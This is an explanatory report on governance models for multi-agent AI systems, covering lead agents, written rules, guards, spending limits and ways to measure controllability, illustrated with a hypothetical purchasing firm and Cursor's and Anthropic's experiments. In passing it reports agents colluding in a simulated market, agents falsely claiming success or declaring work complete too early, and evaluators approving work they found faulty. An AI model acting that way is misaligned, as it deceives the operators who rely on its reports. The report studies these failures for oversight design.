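# Governance models for multi-agent AI systems: hierarchical, prescriptive, democratic, economic and emergent

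## What governing a group of AI agents involves

A governance model for a multi-agent AI system determines who makes decisions, which rules apply, who enforces them and how they change. Five models recur. In hierarchical governance, a lead agent or a chain of them assigns and reviews the other agents' work. In prescriptive governance, designers fix roles, procedures and limits before the agents run. In democratic governance, the agents vote on decisions or rules. In economic governance, bids, prices, budgets and penalties steer the agents. In emergent governance, conventions and divisions of labour form through interaction, without anyone imposing them.

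The problem of governing a group of agents is older than language models. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) traces the contract net, a standard method of assigning work among programs, to 1980. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) notes that older agents ran on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, whereas the behaviour of newer ones comes from a language model whose knowledge nobody can easily inspect. This matters for governance because a designer could expect a rule written into an older agent's code to run, while a language model takes a rule as part of its input text and may or may not act on it.

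### Agents and multi-agent systems

An agent is a program in which a language model plans and takes actions with tools to reach a goal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it. A program that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent, because it has no such loop.

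A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not they share an owner. Agents can interact through messages, calls from one program to another, or a file they both read and edit. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents, since each works from its own context, but a thousand copies of a chatbot that each serve a different customer and never affect one another's work do not form a multi-agent system.

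Some researchers want a narrower definition. Bădică and colleagues report a complaint from within the field that many systems labelled "multi-agent" lack genuine autonomy and social interaction. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, would not call a planner, an executor and a reviewer that jointly write code a society, because none of the three has its own objective. That limit on the word "society" is reasonable, but the broad definition suits questions of governance better, because a planner and a reviewer can still produce conflicting verdicts on whether the code is finished, and something has to settle the conflict. Words such as "decide", "vote" and "negotiate" describe what these programs output and do not imply human-like understanding or intent. Reid and colleagues give the same caution about their own terms.

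As an example, a hypothetical firm uses twelve agents to handle its purchasing. They read requests from staff, find suppliers, compare quotes and place orders. The firm is both the principal (the party the agents act for) and the operator (the party that runs the system and can intervene in it). A human must approve orders above 5,000 dollars.

### Why checking each agent is not enough

Suppose the firm tests all twelve agents one by one and finds no fault. An employee then requests $9,000 worth of laptops. Two suppliers each have half the stock, so two agents each order $4,500 worth, one from each supplier. Neither agent has exceeded its limit, but the firm has spent $9,000 on one request without human approval.

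Reid and colleagues argue that failures in such systems cannot be broken down into the failures of individual agents, so governance has to address the whole system. They give two further reasons. One agent's error can spread or grow as others build on it. Copies made from a single specification also share its flaws, so many agents can fail in the same way at once, which independently minded employees rarely do.

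Experiments have produced group effects that tests of single agents would miss. Lee and colleagues cite work by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which populations of language-model agents developed strong collective biases although the individual agents showed none. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of agents in a simulated market where each agent ran a firm, chose how much of several products to make, and tried to maximise profit. Without governance, the agents colluded severely in half of the runs. Each agent sought profit, as a firm would want it to, and the harm came from what the two did together.

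Both settings are small and stylised. The first involved only two competing conventions among near-identical agents, as Lee and colleagues note, and the second had two firms. The results show that harmless-looking agents can form a harmful group, but do not show how often this happens in deployed systems. Single-agent tests can still be useful, because many of the failures that Reid and colleagues examine begin as an ordinary error in one agent, which such a test might catch.

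### Neither law nor wiring

Governance inside a group of AI agents applies to the agents themselves while they work, and its rules may be as minor as which agent may cancel an order. The term "AI governance" usually means something else, such as international institutions that address states and companies. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts proposals for new institutions of this kind into seven models, including bodies that would build scientific consensus, coordinate regulation or enforce standards.

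Dismissal and legal liability deter people, but not a running copy of a program that may vanish when its task ends. Reid and colleagues therefore want an identifiable person or organisation to be accountable for each agent. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents with different owners, passes rewards and sanctions on to the responsible human for a similar reason.

Governance also differs from the routing of messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly separates the two by defining an agent system as a set of agents, a shared environment, a communication topology and an orchestration policy. The topology is the pattern of who passes work or messages to whom. The policy determines how to combine the agents' outputs, whether a coordinating agent can override the others, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the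 work ends.

The same communication topology can support different forms of governance. Suppose eleven of the purchasing agents can exchange messages only with the twelfth. Governance is hierarchical if that central agent hands out tasks and reviews the results, economic if it collects bids and awards each task to the lowest bidder, and democratic if it counts votes and announces the winner. Topology still constrains what is possible, since an agent cannot review work that never reaches it.

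### Four questions, five models

Any governance model specifies who decides, where the rules come from, who enforces them, and how they change.

Governing a group of AI agents includes deciding who does which task and whether a result is good enough. Norms are rules about what agents must, may or must not do. Designers often write them down in a constitution for the agents to read.

Enforcement comes in two main forms, a distinction Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues take from older research on agents and norms. Regimentation makes a forbidden act impossible. In the purchasing firm, this could be a guard, software outside the model that blocks any order above 5,000 dollars until a human approves it. Enforcement in the narrower sense leaves the act possible but watches for it and penalises it, for instance by cutting the budget of an agent that has placed an unapproved order. Stating the limit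 in the agents' instructions neither blocks such an order nor penalises it, so it works only as far as the models comply.

The question of how rules change is easy to overlook because a system can run for a while without an answer. Eventually, somebody at the firm will notice the split laptop order and want a rule against it. The operator could write that rule, a lead agent could add it to its instructions, or the agents could vote on it. Revising norms after observed failures is known as meta-governance in the same older research.

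*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) divides governance differently, into who proposes, who reviews, who executes and how errors get corrected. These questions follow a single task through the group. They don't cover where the rules come from or how they are revised, and in the paper's experiments the rules stay fixed while the agents work. Lee and colleagues add a useful question about what information each agent can see. It belongs under both decisions and enforcement, since an agent cannot consider or punish what it cannot observe.

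| Model | Who decides | Where the rules come from | Who enforces them | How they change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A lead agent, or a chain of them | The lead agent's instructions, within limits that the operator sets | The lead agent, by rejecting or reassigning work | The lead agent issues new instructions |
| Prescriptive | Each agent within a fixed role; designers settle the rest beforehand | Designers, before the agents run | Guards, and gates (review steps that can reject work or send it back) | Designers rewrite them |
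| Democratic | The agents, by a count of votes | Proposals that win a vote | Software or agents that carry out the result | Another vote |
| Economic | Each agent for itself, given prices and budgets; bids settle who gets a task | Whoever designs the market | Fines, exhausted budgets and lost business | Prices move with trade; the designer alters the trading rules |
| Emergent | Each agent, in response to what the others do | Repeated interaction | Other agents, through imitation, exclusion or loss of reputation | Gradual drift |

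These five categories are a working classification drawn from several lines of research, not an established taxonomy, and they overlap. In the contract net, for example, a manager agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager awards it to the best bidder. Moore classes this as centralised control because the manager has the authority to delegate, but the bidding is economic. Moore also describes groups that vote for a temporary leader, which then directs the rest until the task is done. In *AgentCity*, agents propose and vote on rules that then bind them, so the rules are made democratically but form the kind of written code that prescriptive governance relies on.

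Almost every governance model has prescriptive elements. Somebody has to set the majority that a vote requires, or decide whether the lowest bid always wins, before the first vote or auction. The labels therefore suit answers to individual governance questions better than whole systems. For example, the purchasing firm might use a lead agent to assign work, an auction to choose among suppliers, and a guard that no agent can alter to enforce its 5,000-dollar limit.

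### Rival classifications

Research on normative multi-agent systems studies agents whose behaviour depends on explicit or shared norms, and it classifies these systems by where the norms come from. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes three approaches. Prescriptive norms come from outside the group as formal obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Emergent norms arise from repeated interaction and social learning, and the agents sanction or reward one another. Hybrid systems start with norms from a designer and let them develop. A dissertation, *Governing Governance* (2017), similarly distinguishes bottom-up control, top-down governance, and a mixture in which compliance comes from below and control from above.

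These schemes cover the source of rules well but offer little detail on who assigns the work, so they don't distinguish between a lead agent, a ballot and an auction. They do, however, show a weakness in the list of five models. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) discusses norm synthesis, in which software adds new norms while the agents are running. After two agents clash, for example, it can prohibit the action that came just before the conflict. Such a norm looks prescriptive because it is explicit and comes from above, but no designer wrote it in advance.

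Fei and colleagues start from historical political institutions and distil four patterns of message flow:

- A pipeline passes work down a fixed line of stages.
- A gated pipeline adds review stages that can reject work, in some designs by sending it back for revision.
- In an autonomous cluster, a coordinating agent distributes work to units that run in parallel, and a later stage collects their results.
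- In the consensus pattern, one agent makes a proposal and several others vote on it at the same time, with a majority, weighted or unanimous count.

The patterns are precise enough to program, and the comparisons that Fei and colleagues ran with them count as controlled tests of governance models. But the patterns don't include markets or emergent conventions. A pipeline may also be prescriptive or hierarchical, depending on whether a designer or a lead agent set its stages.

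Kim and colleagues vary more directly which agents can communicate. Their independent agents work without contact, and an aggregator combines their outputs without comparing them. Centralised agents communicate only with an orchestrator, another name for a lead agent. Decentralised agents all exchange messages with one another over rounds of debate, and hybrid systems combine an orchestrator with some direct exchange between the other agents. This sequence isolates the effect of each type of contact, as intended, and Kim and colleagues state that it covers only communication topology. It does not cover how rules are made and revised, or distinguish a group that votes from one that gradually forms a habit, since both can use the same all-to-all network.

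The position paper *Organizing a Society of Language Models* (Ferreira, Silva and Martins, 2024) has the classification closest to the five-way list. It separates structures from mechanisms. The structures are hierarchical, flat, dynamic (the tiers rearrange themselves as the task changes) and federated (semi-autonomous clusters under common oversight). The mechanisms are direct communication, voting and markets. This separation explains the overlaps, because a hierarchy can contain a market. But neither set includes rules written in advance or conventions that nobody designed, and anyone choosing an arrangement needs to consider both. All of these schemes also leave open who owns the agents, which affects how much of any model an operator can impose.

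### Predictable, brittle, adaptive, controllable

A common claim is that predictable governance models are brittle, while adaptive ones are hard to control. Testing this requires a way to measure how predictable, brittle, adaptive and controllable a model is.

A group is predictable if it gives similar outcomes across repeated runs under the same conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for single agents that also works for groups if one scores the group's final result. The group runs each task several times, and *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The consistency for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. If the purchasing agents complete a certain order in ten runs out of ten, the score is 1. At eight out of ten it is 0.36, and at five out of ten it is 0. Ten failures out of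 ten also score 1, so a predictable group may still perform badly.

Recording only whether agents succeed or fail can hide differences in how they act. The agents might complete an order every time but choose a different supplier and pay a different price on each occasion. Rabanser and colleagues measure these differences separately, comparing the sequences of actions across runs and the variation in costs. They use "consistency" for what this section calls predictability, and "predictability" for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual rate of success.

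A group is brittle if it performs much worse when conditions differ from those it was designed for. The measure is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal ones, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues apply it to three sorts of change: faults in tools, harmless alterations to the environment such as a new date format, and rewordings of the instructions. If the purchasing group completes 90 percent of requests normally and 45 percent after a supplier rearranges its catalogue, the ratio is 0.5. How low a ratio counts as brittle is a judgement best made before the test. The success rates should be reported with the ratio, because a group that succeeds 20 percent of the time in both conditions also scores 1.

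An adaptive group can change how it works when conditions change, without anyone redesigning it. Testing this requires a longer run, in which the tester changes the conditions partway through, leaves the code and instructions alone, and measures whether performance recovers. Suppose the group's success rate falls from 90 to 45 percent when the catalogue changes, then climbs to 81 percent over the next hundred requests. The group has recovered 36 of the 45 points it lost, or 80 percent. The tester also needs to confirm that the agents now work differently, for example by comparing how often they take each type of action before and after the change, because performance could also recover if the supplier restored the old catalogue. If the success rate never falls, the group is robust, but the test doesn't show whether it can adapt.

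A group is controllable if an operator's intervention changes what the group does. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, covers how far a system's state is observable, how control passes out of the system and what resources the transfer takes. BSI, the British standards body, describes intervention as a transfer of control between the AI system and a human or another external agent. The AI Standards Hub, an online resource on AI standards, adds that the transfer should be easy to carry out within a reasonable time and that its effectiveness needs testing.

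To test this in the purchasing firm, the operator could instruct the agents to stop buying from one supplier at random moments in a series of runs. A matching series would run without the instruction, because some groups would have dropped that supplier anyway. The difference between the two series in later orders to the supplier measures the effect of the intervention, and the number of orders placed after the instruction before buying stops measures the delay.

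Under these definitions, a group of agents can be both adaptive and well controlled. The twelve agents could divide their work differently every day, and the operator could still stop their spending within seconds if every payment passed through an account that the operator can freeze.

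## Hierarchical governance, with a lead agent in charge

A lead agent takes a goal from a person, divides it into tasks, and delegates each task to a worker agent with a stated scope. The workers are kept apart while they work. Each returns a written handoff to the lead agent, which reviews the results and revises its plan. Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses because it handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination overhead.

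### Dividing the goal

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends that a lead divide work by the information each agent needs. It advises against dividing by type of work, where one agent plans, another writes and a third tests. An agent that writes a piece of software should also write its tests, because it already has the reasoning behind the code. In one experiment with a separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, the agents used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on coordination than on the work. By this logic, each agent in the purchasing firm should handle a whole request, from finding suppliers to placing the order.

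The designer also chooses whether a model or ordinary code determines the sequence of steps. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues for code, because a model samples the next step from a probability distribution and may choose differently next time. A sequence fixed in code is more predictable, but it can handle only the situations its designers foresaw, so it suits routine orders better than finding a substitute for a discontinued part.

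A hierarchical system can separate planning from choosing workers. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a planner divides the task into subtasks without knowing which workers exist, and a second component matches the subtasks to workers. The operator can then change the pool of workers without retraining the planner.

Lead agents can delegate too little or too much. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of leads trained by trial and reward, describes some that stop delegating and others that send nearly everything to one slightly better worker. Anthropic's early research system delegated too much, starting 50 subagents for simple queries, according to a passage that the developer Simon Willison quotes.

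### One level or several

A tree of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links, whatever its shape, because every agent except the lead has exactly one superior. A flat group, in which any agent may message any other, has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. The twelve purchasing agents need 11 links in a tree, compared with 66 pairs in a flat group. With twenty-four agents, the numbers would be 23 and 276.

If the tree has only one level below the lead, all 11 links end at the lead, which has to read every report. If the firm put three sub-leads between the lead and the remaining eight workers, the tree would still have 11 links, but the lead would read only three reports.

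Each added level can distort a message. If a message stays intact 95 percent of the time at each level, and losses at different levels are independent, it stays intact over three levels 0.95³ of the time, or about 86 percent. If a worker at the bottom of one branch discovers something that matters to a worker at the bottom of another, the message has to go up three levels and down three. It arrives intact 0.95⁶ of the time, or about 74 percent, whereas in a flat group it would cross only one link.

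The 95 percent is an assumption, and a lead that checks messages against the original request could repair some of the losses. The direction of the effect matches what practitioners report. Anthropic warns that critical details often get lost or summarised away over several handoffs through a lead, and *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that a planted error spread to more stages in deeper chains.

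### Delegating with a stated scope

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as assigning a task, transferring authority, responsibility and accountability for it, and specifying roles and boundaries. Course slides from UT Austin present this as a short contract with four fields: the objective, the expected output, the tools the worker may use, and the boundaries, including a budget. For example, a purchasing lead might ask a worker to find fifteen laptops that meet a specification and return a comparison of three quotes. The contract might let the worker use supplier catalogues but forbid it to place an order.

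Several kinds of limit can apply to the authority that a lead passes on. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation from these narrower forms:

- Scoped delegation gives the worker only a subset of what the delegator may do.
- Conditional delegation holds only in stated circumstances, such as within one region.
- Depth-bounded delegation limits how many times agents can pass the authority on.
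- Group delegation requires approval from several principals.

Coding tools already use some of these limits. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the built-in subagents inherit the permission rules of the agent that started them, and most have a restricted set of tools, according to its documentation.

Scoped delegation alone would not have prevented the split laptop order, because a lead could give each of two workers a spending limit slightly below its own. For money, the lead has to divide its limit among the workers instead of copying it, and a guard can ensure that their limits add up to no more than the lead's.

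A clear scope doesn't help if the lead misstates the task. In *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026), lead agents passed simple factual questions to workers that could search the web. One question asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel newer than the lead's training data. The lead told its worker to find the release year of a song with the same title. The worker correctly reported 2015, which was the wrong answer to the user's question. A worker would have some chance of noticing such a mistake if it also received the user's original words.

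Agents also have trouble recovering from vague instructions. Chen and colleagues gave a Claude agent ambiguous instructions in a short chain of arithmetic steps, and it reached the correct final result in about 30 percent of 30 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 47 percent.

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, sorts delegation failures into three kinds, each of which leaves a different record. If the lead never delegates a necessary task, the log lacks the later stages, though the earlier work may be correct. If it delegates with too little information, the log contains the call, but the message lacks something the worker needs. If it delegates too early, the worker starts before its dependencies exist, for example by reviewing code that no agent has submitted.

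### Isolating the workers

An isolated worker starts with a fresh context containing little besides its task. In coding systems it may also have its own copy of the files, so one worker's half-finished changes don't disrupt another's work. The UT Austin slides give three reasons for isolation: a reviewer that did not choose a solution can criticise it without contradicting itself, old logs don't take up the model's attention, and each worker can have instructions suited to one role.

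Isolation increases token use, because several agents must read overlapping background and then summarise their results for one another. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Isolation also prevents workers from warning each other. If one purchasing agent finds that a supplier has stopped shipping, the other ten will keep requesting quotes from it until the lead recognises that the news affects them and passes it on.

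### Handoff, review and replanning

A handoff should cover more than the result. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, eventually settled on a coding system in which workers also reported concerns, findings and any departures from the plan.

In experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues, lead agents received only their workers' final answers, without the record of failed searches. When a website refused access to a page, a single agent that did its own searching still answered about 73 percent of the affected questions correctly, while systems that delegated the searches to workers answered 52 to 54 percent correctly. The single agent could see which source had failed and try another. Telling workers to report such failures helped only to a limited extent, so missing information probably explains only part of the difference.

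The power to reject work can belong to the lead, a separate reviewer or a judge that assesses the whole result at the end. Agents are poor judges of their own output. In an account of its long-running coding experiments, Anthropic describes agents that confidently praised mediocre work. Anthropic added a separate evaluator, which agreed with the coding agent on what counted as "done" before coding began. The evaluator then used the finished application as a person would and failed the work if any criterion fell below a threshold. It needed several rounds of tuning because early versions found real faults and then justified approving the work anyway. A review loop also needs a maximum number of attempts and a fallback, such as asking a human, or it may never end.

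Leads can also fail to accept correct answers. In tests by Stojanovska and colleagues, leads openly disputed no more than 0.3 percent of correct answers, but sent the same task out again after 6 to 9 percent of them. One lead rejected a correct publication date of 2016 because it recalled the date as 2022.

After the review, a lead with a fixed plan moves to the next step, while a lead with a revisable plan can add, drop or reorder tasks. Repeating a failed task is a weak form of replanning. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it worked for faulty tools, but when the agent had corrupted information, each retry reproduced the error. The lead has to find and correct the faulty input first. The lead also has to recognise when the goal is complete, and the survey of trained leads found no work that explicitly trains this decision.

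### Cursor's coding experiments

Cursor tried several of these choices in turn while using agents to build a web browser from scratch, as Wilson Lin describes in a February 2026 post, *Towards self-driving codebases*. A single agent lost track of the project and repeatedly claimed success when it was far from finished, so Cursor switched to groups of agents.

Cursor's first group of agents had no lead. The agents had equal roles and shared a coordination file, where each one checked what the others were doing and claimed a task. An agent had to lock the file before editing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. But agents held the locks for too long, failed to release them, or edited the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of one to three and spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then tried a version without locks, which reduced the waiting, but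 there was still no agent responsible for the whole project, and the agents chose small, safe changes over difficult ones.

The second design separated the roles. A planner wrote out the approach, an executor acted as lead agent and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems but was too rigid. Each round lasted as long as its slowest worker, and agents that had started on the wrong approach could not change it until the next round.

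Cursor then dropped the judge and merged the planner into the executor, which ran continuously and could change its plan at any time. The new executor had to plan, explore, assign tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when the work was finished. It began to pause at random, stopped launching workers, did the coding itself and declared the project complete too early. Lin attributes these problems to the executor having too many roles at once.

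The final design kept the revisable plan but divided the planning among agents. A root planner was responsible for the whole goal and wrote no code. It could hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which could divide its part again. Each worker had its own copy of the code and communicated with no other agent, except to send a single handoff to the planner that had requested the task. Planners continued to receive handoffs after they finished planning, so they could revise the plan in light of new information.

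This system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) per hour. The average was much lower: Willison, who interviewed Lin, counted nearly 30,000 commits in the whole project, while a full week at the peak rate would have produced 168,000.

Cursor originally included an integrator, an agent that checked quality and merged everyone's changes. It soon became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to pass their work through it. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that workers could already resolve conflicts themselves, so Cursor removed the integrator.

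Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be error-free. Under the strict rule, one small mistake could halt the whole system, because many agents would abandon their own tasks to fix it and then overwrite each other's repairs. Lin reports that after the change, errors appeared and disappeared at a low, steady rate. He recommends a final repair pass before release. Tolerating errors temporarily makes sense for code that nobody is using yet, but not for purchases, because payments are hard to undo.

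The sequence is informative but not a controlled experiment, because Cursor changed its models and prompts along the way. Cursor also judged the designs largely by throughput, which can mislead, as a July 2026 test illustrates. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared the older system with a redesigned one on the same task, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its manual, with the same models and time limit. With one of the models, the older system made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the pace of its successor. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, at an accelerating rate, and Cursor had to pause it. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours and passed 80 percent of a hidden test suite.

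The July result also qualifies the earlier advice to let conflicts settle by themselves. The redesigned system still has planners and workers, but has more governance. Planners must ensure that no two branches decide the same design question, and agents record decisions in shared documents. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, which partly restores the integrator's job without making all work pass through it. Across four combinations of models, the new system passed 73 to 85 percent of the tests after four hours, while the old one passed 11 to 77 percent. Cursor introduced many changes together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them improved the results.

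The same experiment suggests that an operator can save money by using a strong model only for the lead. A run with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, while one with Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker achieved similar quality for $1,339. In the cheaper run, the planner accounted for about two-thirds of the cost despite producing a small fraction of the tokens.

### A CEO agent over a shopkeeping agent

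In Cursor's system, the lead mainly divided work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested whether a lead could impose discipline. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money, partly because it gave staff discounts and free items whenever they pressed for them. For the second phase, Anthropic put a CEO agent called Seymour Cash in charge of Claudius. The CEO set sales targets, received reports and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

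After the CEO arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But the CEO approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. At night the two agents sometimes had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence".

The shop's finances improved, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic gives the CEO little credit for this and writes that the shop may have made money in spite of the CEO. Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which usually led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. Better tools also helped, including an inventory system that always showed what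 the shop had paid for each item. Another new agent, which handled only custom merchandise, worked better than the CEO, and Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of roles.

Anthropic also introduced newer models and better prompts during phase two, and staff gradually tired of haggling, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the CEO or of the procedures. An operator should still count every way the same loss can occur, because a fall in discounts is less impressive alongside a rise in refunds.

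Anthropic attributes the CEO's weakness to the fact that it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for later delivery, both agents were ready to proceed until another employee pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. In a separate newsroom trial, outsiders got the CEO's authority set aside, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

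### How the failures show in logs

An operator can detect many failures of a hierarchy by recording every message, action and command output with a time, as Cursor did.

When the lead is a bottleneck, the delay between a worker's handoff and the lead's response keeps growing. Suppose the eleven purchasing workers each send a report every ten minutes, and the lead needs one minute to read each one. Eleven reports arrive in the time it takes to read ten, so the backlog grows by six reports an hour. Adding workers lengthens the delay without increasing the number of completed requests. The firm could add sub-leads, ask for shorter reports or let routine results bypass the lead. Counts of messages or commits are a poor measure of completed work, as Cursor's 68,000 commits show.

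The lead is also a single point of failure. If it crashes, the workers finish their current tasks and then nothing new appears in the log. A lead can also keep running but stop issuing tasks before the goal is complete, as Cursor's continuous executor did. An alarm that goes off after a set period without new tasks would catch both failures. Recovery is easier if the plan is stored outside the lead's context. According to Willison, the lead in Anthropic's research system saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off any context that grows too long. A replacement lead could start from that saved plan.

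A lead working from an outdated plan assigns tasks that conflict with what workers have already reported. If a worker reports at 10:00 that a supplier has discontinued a laptop and the lead orders that laptop at 10:30, the lead has not updated its plan. If the worker discovered the problem but left it out of its handoff, the reporting is at fault, and the problem will appear in the worker's own log. Stojanovska and colleagues observed this reporting failure when a lead directed a worker to a World Bank page that blocked automated access. The worker did not report the block, and the lead's repeated requests were blocked too.

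Shared blind spots are the hardest failure to find, because the log contains only agreement. A very high approval rate is a reason to look closer, though it may only mean that the workers are doing good work. The operator can check by planting errors. If the purchasing firm slips ten overpriced quotes into the queue and the lead approves nine, its approval of the other quotes means little. Using a different model for review or changing what the reviewer sees may help. Lin describes tests in which some reviewers saw a worker's full record, some saw only its output and others saw only the codebase. No single type of reviewer caught everything, but combining reviewers with different weaknesses caught more.

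## Prescriptive governance, with rules written in advance

Anthropic used prescriptive governance in its office shop when it made price checks mandatory, and by its account the checks helped the shop more than the CEO agent did. Such a rule doesn't rely on a lead agent's judgement, so it still applies when the lead and its workers share a blind spot. Its success depends on what the designers foresaw and how the system enforces it.

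### Social laws for robots and programs

The theory behind written rules for agents goes back to research on robots in the 1990s. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied "social laws" that designers set in advance to let programs by different programmers coexist. The paper applies the idea to mobile robots. If every robot in a warehouse keeps to the right, for example, two robots never meet head-on in an aisle and have nothing to negotiate.

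A law that forbade all movement would also prevent collisions, but no robot could deliver anything. In this theory, a law is therefore useful only if agents can still achieve their goals while obeying it. If several laws pass that test, *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing one that constrains the agents as little as possible, because it leaves them the most freedom to change their behaviour when their abilities or goals change.

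The early theory also assumed that agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998) notes that if each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational for an agent to follow. Language models may break rules even within a single firm, because a model that receives a rule as text may fail to act on it.

Later research on normative multi-agent systems, which had its own symposium by 2005 (AISB's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*), treated norms as explicit objects that software can store, check and enforce. One result was the electronic institution, a software layer that specifies roles, permitted messages and penalties but not how each agent works internally. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who trace this history, call monitoring a persistent bottleneck because software in an open system can often record only part of what the agents do.

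### Blocking an act or penalising it

Regimentation makes a forbidden act impossible, even for an agent that has misread the rule. It requires software at the point where the act would take effect, and that software must recognise the act before it happens. A spending limit suits this approach because every payment passes through an account, where software can compare the amount with the limit. A rule against favouring one supplier would be hard to enforce this way, since no single order reveals favouritism.

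Enforcement penalises violations afterwards, so it can use evidence from hundreds of orders to deal with favouritism, but the penalty has to cost the agent more than it gained from the violation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write this condition as *pS* ≥ Δ*π*, where *p* is the probability that monitoring leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δ*π* is the extra profit per round from breaking the rule. If an agent gains 100 dollars from a violation and monitoring catches a quarter of violations, the sanction has to cost at least 400 dollars. The formula counts the gain from only one round. An agent that can break the rule for four rounds before anyone acts gains 400 dollars, so the sanction would have to cost at least 1,600 dollars.

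A fine also affects a language model only through the text the model reads and the goals in its instructions. The agents in the purchasing firm have instructions to fill requests, not to earn money, so a fine might not change their behaviour. Cutting the budget they need for their orders would be more likely to change it.

### Turning the 5,000-dollar limit into a working rule

The designer first states the norm precisely. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use a grammar from political science that divides a norm into six parts. It gives the following rule for the purchasing firm.

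| Part | What it settles | The purchasing limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Whom the rule covers | Every purchasing agent |
| Deontic | Whether the act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden | Forbidden |
| Aim | The act | Committing money |
| Object | What the act applies to | More than 5,000 dollars in total for one staff request |
| Condition | When the rule applies | No human has approved the spending |
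| Or else | What follows | The order waits for a human |

The object is the most important part here. The firm's original limit applied to each order, so two laptop orders of 4,500 dollars went through. A limit on the total for one request would have stopped the second order.

The designer then decides where to put the rule. A rule in the prompt can only influence what an agent proposes. A rule in the ordering tool can block an order, but not one that an agent places through a form on the supplier's website. Every tool can use the same external record of requests, approvals and payments, which agents can read but not edit. The firm can combine these approaches by explaining the limit in the prompt and enforcing it at the payment account.

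The guard also needs reliable information. If it uses a total that an agent typed into the order form, it will repeat any mistake in the form. It would do better to read the original request, the approvals that staff have recorded and the payments that the bank has confirmed. The guard can also fail when two orders for the same request arrive together. If it counts only completed payments, it will get a total of zero both times and approve both orders. To prevent this, it has to reserve the money for one order before it checks the next.

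Finally, the designer chooses what happens after a rule blocks an order. The system could end the task, which is safe but wastes the work already done. It could hold the order for a human to review, which delays it. Or it could return control to the agent with the reason for the refusal, so the agent can look for a cheaper quote or request approval. Returning control preserves the most work, but it gives the agent a chance to try another forbidden approach.

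### An urgent order and two ordinary ones

Suppose the cooling unit in the firm's server room fails at seven in the evening, and a replacement costs $5,100. The guard holds the order until the approver arrives the next morning, and by then the servers have shut down. That same evening, two departments each order $3,000 of office chairs from the same supplier. Both orders pass, even under the improved rule, because they belong to separate requests. A human who saw them together might have asked for a bulk discount or questioned whether the firm needed $6,000 of chairs.

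The guard made no error in these decisions. The firm wants a human to review purchases that deserve attention, and the rule uses the amount as a substitute for judging which ones do. This works well as long as urgent orders are small and each large purchase is made in a single request.

Fixed rules are brittle because such a substitute can stop working while the rule stays the same. Suppose 10 of the firm's 200 weekly orders exceed the limit, and the approver can review 15 a week. If prices rise and 30 orders now exceed the limit, the backlog grows by 15 orders every week, even though the agents and the guard work as before.

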